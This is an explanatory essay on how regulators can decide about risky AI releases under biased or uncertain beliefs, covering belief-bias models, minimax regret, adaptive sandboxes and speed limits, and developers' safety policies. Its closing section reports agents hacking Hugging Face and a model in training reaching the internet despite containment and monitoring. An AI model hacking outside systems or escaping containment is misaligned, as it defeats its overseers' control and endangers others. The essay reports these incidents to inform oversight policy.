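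A simplified version of their main example shows how large this effect can be. Results equal an official's ability plus the state of the world, minus 0.9 for each point of difference between the official's policy and that state. Suppose ability and the state of the world are both 0, but the official believes their ability is 1.

If the policy stays fixed at 0, which is the right setting, the official expects a result of about 1 but gets 0. They attribute the shortfall to the state of the world, which they wrongly conclude is −0.53. This error does no harm because they can't change the policy.

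If the official can adjust the policy, they move it to −0.53 and results get worse. They take this as further bad news about the world and adjust again. The process stops only when they believe the state of the world is −10 and set the policy to match. By then, their mistake of 1 about themselves has led to a mistake of 10 about the world. Results are −9, exactly as they expect, so they see no reason to reconsider.

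Underconfidence does much less damage. An official who underrates their ability by 1 gets better results than they expected and concludes that the world is better than it is. Adjusting the policy to fit this belief makes results worse, which pulls the belief back towards the truth. They settle at 0.53 and lose only 0.47.

This complicates the choice between optimism and pessimism, because too much optimism about its tools can make a regulator too pessimistic about the technology. Suppose a regulator overrates its safety tests and sees more incidents than it expected. It might conclude that developers are hiding things and respond with penalties that make them disclose even less. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with drug policy, where a crackdown makes the problem worse and so seems to justify a harsher one, though they present this as plausible rather than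 as established history. The mechanism has some experimental support. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting biased people experiment and gather new information didn't help them, and in some cases it made their beliefs worse.

### When investors and lenders are biased

AI developers depend on outside money, so their funders' beliefs affect how much they build. *Prudential Policy with Distorted Beliefs* (Dávila and Walther, 2022) shows that whether excessive optimism calls for tighter limits on borrowing depends on who is too optimistic.

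In the model, investors fund a project partly with their own money (equity) and partly with debt. If the project does badly enough, they default and the creditors take what is left, minus bankruptcy costs. The regulator can cap debt per unit of investment, but it can't control total investment.

Creditors are more patient than investors, which gives the investors a reason to borrow. With the discount factors from Dávila and Walther's numerical example, the gain from promising to repay one more dollar is

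0.95 × creditors' probability of repayment − 0.90 × investors' probability of repayment − added cost of default

The first term is what creditors will pay today for the promise, and the second is what investors think the promise will cost them. The table uses invented probabilities and leaves out the cost of default.

| Who is too optimistic | Creditors' probability | Investors' probability | Gain from borrowing |
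|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 90% | 0.045 |
| Creditors | 98% | 90% | 0.121 |
| Investors | 90% | 98% | −0.027 |
| Both | 98% | 98% | 0.049 |

Optimistic creditors charge too little interest, so investors borrow more. Optimistic investors feel sure they will repay, so they find the interest rate too high and use more of their own money instead. When both are optimistic, borrowing rises, because creditors care more about the future and their beliefs therefore have a slightly larger effect.

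A cap on borrowing changes how investors finance the projects they would have started anyway, and it may reduce the number of projects. If creditors are too optimistic, both effects are reasons for a tighter cap, because there is too much debt and investment depends heavily on cheap loans. If only the investors are too optimistic, they already borrow less than the regulator would like, and a cap would do little to restrain their investment. Dávila and Walther conclude that in that case the regulator shouldn't impose a binding cap, and might even want a minimum level of debt, unless borrowing does enough harm to the rest of the economy.

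The paper gives the example of the car-rental company Hertz, which filed for bankruptcy in May 2020. Small investors kept buying its shares even though these were almost certainly worthless, so Hertz began selling new ones. The American securities regulator stopped the sale, in effect preventing Hertz from replacing debt with equity. Under the model, the best policy during the subprime lending boom before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders were probably too optimistic as well, would have been the opposite, a tighter limit on debt.

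#### How far this carries over to AI

AI companies now raise a lot of money from both lenders and shareholders. In November 2026 the Bank of England reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (The Business Times, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That is around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability*, 2026). The Bank also thought that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures. If lenders and shareholders are both too optimistic about AI profits, Dávila and Walther's model favours tighter limits on debt. The Bank's warning doesn't show that they are too optimistic, since heavy borrowing would also make sense if the profits arrived.

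Optimism about profits is also different from optimism about safety. A borrowing limit protects the financial system if AI companies default, but a model that could help someone make a weapon is equally dangerous whether bondholders or shareholders paid for it. Applying the result to AI safety is therefore an extrapolation. Its warning about choosing the wrong policy tool carries over best. If enthusiastic shareholders are driving the AI boom, a limit on debt would barely slow it.

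Dávila and Walther find that higher interest rates reduce investment whichever group is too optimistic, because rates affect how much is invested, not how investors finance it. Central banks are unlikely to set interest rates to make AI safer, but the closest equivalents might be limits on the computing power developers use or conditions on release. A regulator that can block a dangerous release directly has less need to know which of the developer's backers is mistaken.

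A policymaker may need to know where investors' optimism comes from. *Optimal Policy for Behavioral Financial Crises* (Fontanier, 2024) finds an extra reason to intervene when people's biases depend on market prices, for example when investors expect prices to keep rising because they have risen recently. If rising AI share prices are making investors more optimistic, each purchase pushes prices up and adds a little to everyone else's bias. Slowing the boom would then make beliefs more accurate as well as reduce investment. If the optimism comes from a fixed belief about the technology, slowing the boom wouldn't make beliefs more accurate.

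### Correcting a known bias

If a regulator knows that its prior odds are c times too high, it should divide its current odds by c. If its prior odds are three times too low, it should multiply its current odds by three. An estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then becomes odds of 3 to 9, or 25%, which is the cut-off in the small example.

A regulator that misreads evidence needs a correction that grows with the number of flags it has seen. If it has been treating each flag's likelihood ratio of 4 as 2, it needs to double its odds once for every past flag and use the correct ratio for new ones. To tell the two biases apart, it could compare its old forecasts with the outcomes and check whether the error in the log odds stays the same or grows as evidence accumulates.

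In practice, nobody knows c for catastrophic risk from AI. We can't work it out from the record of capability forecasts that were too low, because forecasters may also have misjudged how dangerous a given level of capability is.

#### When the size of the bias is unknown

Suppose a regulator estimates µ at 10% but thinks its odds are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. The true figure is either 53% or 1.1%, and the average of the two is 27%. The average is above 10% because, when a probability is small, multiplying the odds by ten raises it much more than dividing them by ten lowers it. Under the simple rule, where only the average probability matters, the regulator should stop a model that it would have allowed at 10%.

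Anyone could abuse this argument to justify a ban by claiming enough doubt about their own judgement, because the average approaches 50% as the possible error grows. The adjustment also counts the same doubt twice if the original 10% already allowed for it. It makes sense only for a raw estimate, and only if past forecasts suggest errors that large.

A regulator may instead suspect one particular mistake. Suppose it estimates the risk at 10%, fears that the true figure is 30%, and can wait for an answer before an irreversible release. With damage of 4, it should wait if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that its fear is correct. With damage of 20, an estimate of 2% and a fear of 10%, that threshold falls to 9%. If evidence can come only from use, and the regulator must choose between full release and none, the thresholds rise to 75% and 38%. A regulator therefore doesn't always need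 proof that it is too optimistic before acting on that suspicion, especially when waiting sacrifices little.

Correcting for other people's biases is harder still, because a regulator may see their effects without seeing the cause. Dávila and Walther consider a regulator that watches investment rise but doesn't know whether investors or creditors are too optimistic. The regulator can tell from the size of the boom how much the market overvalues investment, but not how strongly a borrowing limit would reduce investment. If it can estimate how likely each explanation is, it should set the limit using the average response. If it can't, they suggest planning for whichever plausible beliefs would distort market values most.

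#### Who corrects the regulator?

All of this assumes that regulators can recognise a bias better than the people they regulate. Dávila and Walther also consider what happens when they can't. If investors and creditors are right but the regulator is too pessimistic about what creditors will get back, it imposes unnecessary limits. If everyone shares the same excessive optimism, a limit would help, but the regulator sees no reason for one. Intervention is therefore most likely to fail in a boom when regulators are also too optimistic, which is when it would be most useful.

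Experience may not correct officials' overconfidence. Heidhues and colleagues cite research showing that many chief executives remain overconfident despite constant scrutiny and feedback. They know of no direct, compelling evidence that politicians are overconfident, but think it plausible that many are.

The objection is strong against a regulator that simply replaces the developer's guess with its own. It is weaker against regulation in general, because leaving the decision to the developer means relying on the developer's bias instead. Even with imperfect beliefs, a regulator can improve on that if it is on the right side of the cut-off more often than the developer, particularly when mistakes are serious. The regulator also has no direct stake in the profits from a release, though officials who get blamed for disasters and get no credit for safe products may lean too far towards caution.

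Heidhues and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of power are a partial safeguard because they can interrupt self-defeating learning. A new government with a different theory will try a different policy before its own errors build up. This seems to conflict with Guillouet and Martimort's case for institutions with long memories. An AI regulator could get some of the benefits of both by keeping its records and past forecasts permanently while regularly appointing people with different views to interpret them.

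## Which rules work tolerably well even if beliefs are wrong?

A regulator that doesn't know the size or direction of its bias can't correct for it, but it can look for a robust policy, one that works acceptably under many possible beliefs rather than best under one. The difference rules of monetary policy are robust in this sense because they don't require an estimate of the natural rate. For a risky release, the regulator first has to decide what counts as acceptable, and the two usual criteria can lead to opposite decisions.

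### The best worst case

Under the maximin criterion, a regulator judges each policy by its worst outcome across the cases it considers possible, and picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. In the earlier two-period example, a release is irreversible and evidence comes only from use. Suppose the regulator has narrowed the risk to either 10% or 30% but can't say which is more likely. A full release is worth 1.14 if the risk is 10% and −0.38 if it is 30%. A ban is worth zero in both cases, so a maximin regulator bans the model. It would do the same even if the release were worth 1,000 at the 10% risk, because only the worst outcome counts. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats a common complaint that maximin is "unreasonably pessimistic".

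Robust control limits how bad the worst case can be. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Lars Peter Hansen, Thomas Sargent and colleagues, 2006), a decision-maker starts from an approximating model, a best guess that they don't fully trust, and imagines an opponent who distorts it to do them as much harm as possible. Relative entropy (also called Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the size of the distortion. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* sets out a version in which the opponent incurs a penalty θ for each unit of distortion.

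Neither source discusses AI, but the method is easy to apply to the simple release rule. The regulator's best guess is µ and the opponent replaces it with µ′. The regulator allows a release only if the lowest value the opponent can achieve for

b − µ′d + θ × (relative entropy of µ′ from µ)

is above zero. The opponent's best move is to multiply the odds of danger by e^(d/θ). With b = 1, d = 4 and θ = 4, that turns a 10% risk into 23%, and the regulator's cut-off falls from 25% to 16.5%. At θ = 1 the cut-off is about 3%. As θ grows, distortion becomes too expensive for the opponent and the cut-off returns to 25%.

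So a lot depends on θ. One way to choose it is to admit only distortions that the available data couldn't easily rule out. That works for inflation, which has decades of quarterly figures, but four years without an AI catastrophe rule out very little. A fixed θ also makes the rule too strict when the stakes are high. With damage of 100, the cut-off is 1% under the simple rule, but keeping θ at 4 lowers it to about four in a trillion, which no model could ever meet.

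### The smallest maximum regret

Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved if the truth had been known. A regulator using the minimax-regret criterion works out the largest regret each policy could have and picks the policy with the smallest one. In the same example, the regulator can also release the model at half scale and expand only if no harm appears.

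| Policy | Value if risk is 10% | Value if risk is 30% | Regret at 10% | Regret at 30% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1.14 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Half scale first | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The ban that was best under maximin is now the worst of the three, because it gives up so much if the risk is only 10%. The half-scale step is close to the best policy in both cases, though not the best in either. A first step of about 67% does better, with a maximum regret of 0.14. That is close to the 69% a regulator would choose if it put the risk at 20%, so refusing to assign probabilities barely changes the decision in this example.

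The econometrician Charles Manski has long argued for the criterion. As Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains, it often favours splitting a population between two treatments, because a split balances the two possible errors. His formula is about choices such as medical treatments, but it carries over to access to a model. Suppose the regulator can't narrow the risk at all, expects to learn nothing, and can give a share x of users access. If the model is safe, the regret per unit is b(1 − x). If it is dangerous, the regret is (d − b)x. The two are equal when

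x = b/d

This is the same ratio as in the simple rule, but here it sets the share of users who get access instead of a cut-off on belief. With damage of 4, a quarter of users should get access, and with damage of 100, one in a hundred. The calculation assumes that damage shrinks in proportion to use, so it would be a bad guide for a model that a single user could use to start a pandemic.

Manski and two colleagues have also used the criterion for climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to rank the models. The planner treats each credible model as possibly true and minimises the largest regret across them, rather than averaging their forecasts. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* applies the same method to disagreement about the discount rate. An AI regulator could treat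 the forecasts of rival groups this way, though climate modellers at least agree on the basic physics.

### A hard limit with no tax below it

A regulator may also be unsure what the developer knows and wants. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across the possibilities for what the developer knows and wants.

In their model, a developer raises the level of a technology, which could be the amount of computing power used in training or the extent of deployment. The level can't come down again. A higher level helps society if the technology is safe and hurts it if the technology is dangerous. The developer and the regulator start from the same prior and both learn as the level rises, but the developer learns at least as much. Its payoff u depends on society's payoff v through

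u = g(v)

where g is increasing and convex. Convexity makes the developer more willing than society to gamble, as it might be if it bore only part of the damage or were racing a rival. The regulator can set any tax that depends on the level and on what it has learned itself. A ban beyond some level counts as an infinite tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo arrive at an "adaptive sandbox", which leaves growth untaxed up to a limit and prohibits it beyond that. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox sorts sectors by potential damage, while this one caps scale. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information, so it moves as the regulator learns.

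The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than direct control would achieve, because the developer may know only what the regulator knows, and in that case no tax can beat direct control. It then shows that the sandbox always achieves at least that much. If the developer goes to the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging, and the regulator, which likes risk less, would also have wanted to stop had it known the same thing.

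#### How a tax can fail

An invented example shows what goes wrong without the limit. Each unit of scale brings a gain of 1 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the developer loses 3 per unit, and society loses that plus a further 0.1 × l² in total, where l is the level of scale. The developer and the regulator both put the risk at 20%. Society's expected payoff is then 0.2l − 0.02l², which peaks at 0.5 when l = 5. If the regulator expects to learn nothing more, the limit is 5.

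Suppose the regulator instead uses a tax of 0.2 per unit, equal to the expected damage added by the last unit at level 5. At a risk of 20%, the developer breaks even. It then runs a private safety test that catches only 6% of dangerous models. The model passes, and the developer's estimate of the risk falls to 19%. It now expects to make 0.04 on every unit, so it expands as far as it can. Society's expected payoff is −166 if the largest possible scale is 100, and about −18,800 if it is 1,000.

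With a higher tax, the developer would still do the same thing, but only after slightly better news. Under the hard limit, the reassured developer would have stopped at 5, with an expected payoff to society of about 0.7. The 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* points out that a tax that rose steeply enough with scale would also contain the damage. A hard limit is the extreme form of such a tax.

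Koh and Sanguanmoo call the developer's state of mind "weak optimism", meaning that the developer is confident enough to continue, but a regulator with the same belief would not want it to. They prove that the most harmful way for a developer to learn is through a long absence of bad news that keeps it just optimistic enough to take each further step. Rare, extreme harms produce this pattern because nearly every period passes without bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe because developers learn from experience. They reply that a little learning can leave society worse off than none, as in the tax example, where a developer that had learned nothing would have had no reason to expand.

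#### Why growth below the limit is untaxed

With a tax of 0.2 per unit below the limit, the developer would give up as soon as its estimate of the risk rose to 21%, when society would still want a level of about 3.8. With a subsidy of 0.5 per unit, it would carry on until the risk reached 37.5%, although every unit does expected harm to society above 25%. Leaving growth untaxed lets the developer respond to its own news without a push in either direction. (In the 2024 version, where the regulator also values revenue, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part. The fee doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't affect when the developer stops.)

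The November 2025 revision proves a stronger result about policies that have the same guarantee and don't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalising growth. The sandbox does at least as well as any of them against every kind of developer. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this to explain a complaint about real sandboxes for financial products, which more than 50 jurisdictions had set up by 2020. According to a legal review they cite, some regulators became cheerleaders for the firms they had admitted, which amounts to a subsidy.

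The limit is too strict if the developer learns that its technology is completely safe. Society would then want the largest possible scale, but the developer still has to stop at 5. The regulator can't rely on the developer's word, because a weakly optimistic developer would make the same claim. The developer has to produce evidence that the regulator can check, much as a drug company does between the phases of a clinical trial.

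Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, also finds that a ceiling on quantity has the best worst case, here when the regulator doesn't know whether the people who most want a product also do the most harm with it. If they do, a tax would drive away the harmless users first. But if the regulator knows whether the keenest users do more harm or less, a uniform tax can be best, so the argument for hard limits weakens as regulators find out who misuses AI.

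### Adding time: the speed limit

In the sandbox model, the regulator learns only by doing, so it has no reason to hold the technology at one level and wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting and allows the two kinds of learning to depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a system for several years, so neither a long, small trial nor a short, large one would reveal it.

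The developer chooses a level ℓ for each period, which can never fall. To set the policy, the regulator first works out the path it would choose itself, using only its own information, to maximise the expected total of

β^(t−1) × V(µ, ℓ)

over all periods t, where V is society's expected payoff in a period and β is the discount factor. The adaptive speed limit makes this path a ceiling. In each period the developer can grow freely up to the ceiling and can't go past it, and the ceiling for later periods depends on what the regulator learns in the meantime.

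In the simplified two-period example, with a risk of 20% and evidence that comes only from use, the best first step of 69% becomes the cap for the first period. The cap rises to 100% in the second period if no harm appears. If time alone would settle the question, the first-period cap is zero. A regulator that expects some evidence from both use and time would have to work out its own path, but it no longer has to choose between the two models.

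#### What the guarantee covers

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 1 that the speed limit gives society an expected payoff at least as high as direct control by the regulator would. This holds whatever extra information the developer gets, in whatever order, and for every developer whose payoff has the form g(v). No other policy in their model, including taxes that depend on the whole path, offers a better guarantee.

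The proof is harder than for the sandbox because a developer may now stay below the ceiling for a new reason. It may like the technology well enough today but want to see next year's evidence before taking a step it can't reverse. The regulator needs to know that this kind of delay is good for society too. The key inequality is

society's gain from a slower path ≥ (1/g′(0)) × developer's gain from it

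where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Because g is convex, the developer counts extra benefits at a rate of at least g′(0) and extra harms at a rate of at most g′(0). If going slower still looks worthwhile to somebody who weighs things that way, it must be worthwhile for society. In the tax example g′(0) is 1. When bad news raises the risk to 30%, a developer that stays at level 3 instead of going to 5 saves itself 0.4 and saves society 0.88.

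Delay can also give people time to make the technology safer, through research or new institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, provided this is no easier at larger scales. The regulator recalculates its path to include the chance that the technology becomes safe, and uses the new path as the ceiling.

### Why the regulator would keep the limit

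A policy that looks good in advance can still fail because developers know the regulator will later want to abandon it. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never wants to abandon it. In the 2026 paper, this means the regulator can never switch to another policy that would do at least as well against every possible developer and better against some.

By Theorem 2, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust to what developers learn and want. Every other robust policy has the same ceiling but adds some reward for moving up towards it. For example, a regulator might promise a bonus to any developer that reaches the first-year ceiling, to show that it welcomes innovation. The bonus doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee. But halfway through the year, its only remaining effect would be to persuade a developer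 with bad news to keep going, so the regulator would rather cancel it.

Under the speed limit, developers also can't bargain for better terms by stopping early and waiting. A developer that stops below the ceiling reveals that its news is bad enough that the regulator wants it to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to offer it better terms. The ceiling is needed because the regulator can't tell whether a developer pressing against it is strongly or weakly optimistic.

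This is an advantage while developers are still learning how the regulator behaves, because the policy doesn't depend on their believing in future rewards, though they do have to believe that the regulator will enforce the ceiling. The theorem also assumes that the regulator keeps caring about society's payoff, so it doesn't cover a new government with different aims or officials who give in when a large employer threatens to leave.

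### What the limit doesn't protect against

The speed limit is robust to the developer's information and motives, but the regulator computes it from the common prior and its own information, so a biased regulator sets a biased limit. In the tax example, the risk is 20% and the right limit is 5. A regulator that wrongly believes the risk is 10% sets the limit at 30, and society's expected payoff is −12 instead of 0.5. One that wrongly believes it is 30% sets the limit at zero and gives up the 0.5. A wrong limit can still be far better than none, since without one the developer would expand to 100 and the expected payoff would be −180.

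Koh and Sanguanmoo concede in the 2024 version that there is "some tension" in a regulator trusting its own forecasts completely while fearing the worst about what the developer knows. One way to ease this tension is to set the limit by minimax regret, though they don't do this. If the risk could be either 10% or 20% and the developer knows no more than the regulator, a limit of about 15 has a maximum regret of 2.1, compared with 6.3 for the limit that is best at 20% and 12.5 for the one that is best at 10%.

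The hard limit protects against the developer's weak optimism, but not against the regulator's own. A regulator that gives too much weight to years without incidents will also raise the limit too fast.

The common prior also rules out developers that simply disagree with the regulator. An overoptimistic developer does little extra harm, because at worst it will go as far as the ceiling allows, and any news bad enough to stop it would also stop a well-calibrated regulator. An overpessimistic developer might abandon a safe and useful technology, and a ceiling can't make it continue. A ceiling also can't help with a model that would benefit society but earn its developer little, a case the theorem excludes by assuming that developers are at least as willing to take risks as society is.

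A further assumption is that the regulator can measure the technology's level as a single number and stop the developer from exceeding it. Computing power is the obvious measure, and the 2024 version mentions the number of operations used in training, but developers learn to do more with the same amount. In the tax example, suppose the regulator caps computing power at 5 units and efficiency doubles every year. After one year the effective level is 10 and society's expected payoff is zero. After two years it is 20 and the expected payoff is −4, even though the developer has obeyed the cap. Proposals to pace the frontier need to solve the same measurement problem.

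The model also has only one developer. With several, the regulator would have to decide whether to cap each developer or their total, and the cap might not apply to a developer in another country. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They also warn that policymakers can make limits too strict or too lax.

### Is it wise to plan for the worst?

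Critics often call worst-case rules too cautious. One answer is to use them only as a first filter. The buyer in *Robust Procurement Design* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) has a best-guess model but doesn't fully trust it. The buyer first finds every contract with the best worst-case payoff, then picks the one with the highest expected payoff under that model. This helps only when several policies tie for the best guarantee, so it doesn't help in the example with risks of 10% and 30%, where only the ban has a worst case of zero.

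Guarding against the worst case doesn't always sacrifice much expected performance. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, looked for the monetary policy with the best worst case across four models in use at the European Central Bank. Its expected performance was only moderately worse. But the beliefs that would justify the same policy put heavy weight on one of the four models. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this as a general feature, since a few scenarios usually determine the result. Whoever chooses the scenarios may therefore decide the policy. If an official persuades colleagues to add a case in which the risk is 90%, a maximin regulator will act as if that case were true.

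Minimax regret is less sensitive to one terrible scenario, but people can manipulate it by changing the list of options. Suppose a developer prefers a full release to the half-scale step. It proposes a reckless third plan that would be worth 1.6 if the risk is 10% and −2 if it is 30%. Nobody would adopt this plan, but it raises the best achievable result in the first case from 1.14 to 1.6. The maximum regret of the half-scale step rises from 0.23 to 0.69, and that of a full release from 0.38 to 0.46, so full release now has the smallest maximum regret. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* suggests measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one where such manipulation is a danger. A regulator could also refuse to count options that it would never approve.

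To avoid an arbitrary list of scenarios, Manski says researchers should build it from the available data and assumptions that most people find credible. Combining sources can shorten the list. If three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, and separate studies put it at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, then it must lie between 50% and 60%. For catastrophic AI risk, it isn't clear that any source gives bounds this firm. Manski also accepts that decision theory covers only the possibilities someone has thought to list. Minimising regret over those possibilities doesn't protect a regulator against a type of harm it hasn't imagined. That is one reason to make rules easy to revise, and *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies with poor information and extreme risks.

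In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), the macroeconomist Christopher Sims raised the deeper objection that worst-case rules can violate the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event happens should make it without knowing whether it will. A person who violates the principle can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims also complained that economists working on robust monetary policy dealt carefully with minor doubts, such as errors in a model's coefficients, but assumed away major ones, such as the danger of a deflationary spiral.

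Similarly, an AI regulator could adopt a speed limit that is provably robust to whatever developers know, and stop worrying about its own estimate of the risk, which may be the larger source of error. Sims still thought worst-case calculations were useful for testing decisions, provided that policymakers checked what beliefs the results implied.

In the example with risks of 10% and 30%, a ban has the highest expected value only if the average risk is above about 28.6%, which means giving the 30% case a probability of at least 93%. An official who thinks that probability is too high shouldn't support the ban unless they have another reason to.

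## How do developers and governments decide under this uncertainty now?

AI developers and governments have made many decisions about models whose danger they couldn't measure. Four tests help in judging those decisions. Decision-makers should state in advance what would trigger an action, so that others can see whether they follow their own rule. New evidence should keep arriving after the decision, because without it a mistaken belief can last for years. The decision should be reversible in case the risk estimate was wrong. Somebody with no stake in an optimistic answer should check that estimate. Most decisions so far have had only a weak outside check or none.

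### Safeguards before certainty

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy used if-then commitments to tie sets of safeguards to capability thresholds. One set, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), makes it harder to use a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harder for criminal groups to steal its weights.

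In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the policy required these safeguards even for a model below the threshold, unless the company could show that the model was far enough below. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

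This default makes sense when safeguards are cheap. Suppose they cost c per unit of use and prevent a share s of the damage. They are worth having if

µ > c / (s × d)

If the damage is 4 and the safeguards cost 0.05 and prevent three quarters of it, the cut-off for using them is a 1.7% chance of danger, compared with 25% for stopping the model altogether. A developer that puts the chance at 10% should therefore release the model with the safeguards on. Anthropic's actual costs seem to have been modest. Its filters, which scan requests and answers for a narrow class of weapons information, needed only moderate extra computing power in tests, though they sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

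The decision was also easy to reverse, since Anthropic kept testing Opus 4 and could remove the safeguards if the model did not need them. Later evidence did not settle the matter. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

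A study finished after a newer model is released can still be useful if it finds danger. If last year's model could help someone build a weapon, this year's stronger one probably can too. A finding that last year's model was harmless is much weaker evidence that this year's is. Slow studies can therefore give a developer a reason to keep its safeguards but rarely a reason to drop them, so a precaution meant to last until more was known may become permanent.

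Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve its judgement about Opus 4. That matters less than it would for a release without safeguards, because if Anthropic was wrong, its mistake was to spend too much on safety. OpenAI took a similar approach in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk, according to Bloomberg Government.

### Rewriting the rule

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, citing three main reasons. First, capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected, so they did little to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

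The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will grade itself on its published safety goals, which are targets and not hard commitments. In return, Anthropic promises a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions, though Anthropic's models didn't yet require this in February 2026. By July the current version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

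Karnofsky advised publishing rough rules early and improving them with use, and Anthropic's policy has done fairly well by that standard. The company says the policy pushed it to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Version 3 should also produce more evidence than earlier versions and open that evidence to more outside scrutiny.

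But a company that revises its own rule can learn and weaken the rule at the same time. Of Anthropic's three reasons, only the ambiguity of the thresholds concerns how well anyone can measure the danger. The other two, slow governments and requirements that are hard for one company to meet alone, explain why a promise became hard to keep, but they don't make the models safer. The ambiguity doesn't favour looser commitments either, because under the old default a company that couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold had to act as if it had. Anthropic says it did so, but version 3 makes it harder for outsiders to predict what the company would do at the next threshold.

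### Release in stages

As a different precaution, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing in April 2026. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also releases some models to selected partners first.

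A developer can apply a stricter cut-off to more harmful uses by sending risky requests to a weaker model. This requires filters that can distinguish those uses from less harmful ones, but someone defending a network may ask much the same questions as someone attacking it.

Both models ran on hosted services, so Anthropic could still withdraw them. Being able to withdraw them was more important than the trial, because only general release could show how the public would try to misuse Fable 5.

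### OpenAI's two pauses

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the conclusion about Astra as reasons for these decisions.

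OpenAI had stated one of these triggers in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even one the company doesn't plan to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this a commitment to pause, and reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The framework's wording is a little weaker, since OpenAI can continue if it thinks its safeguards are already adequate. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so it isn't clear how much an attack alone would have changed.

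OpenAI learned that it had been monitoring too little. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training runs in which models could use tools. It now monitors all training and testing in which models above a certain capability can use tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. As with ASL-3, the default under uncertainty is caution, but here it is more expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

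About a month after OpenAI announced these changes, a model in training got onto the live internet despite controls meant to prevent it. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's incident report. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume only after checking the repair and attacking its own system to look for other gaps. Training restarted on 1 October without the model involved in the incident.

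A broken assumption is a good trigger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose containment and monitoring each fail 10% of the time, independently, so the probability of an undetected escape is 1%. Once containment is known to have failed, that probability is 10%, even if the monitors work as well as ever. A developer that has written down its assumptions can see that its argument no longer holds before it finds out whether the escape did any harm.

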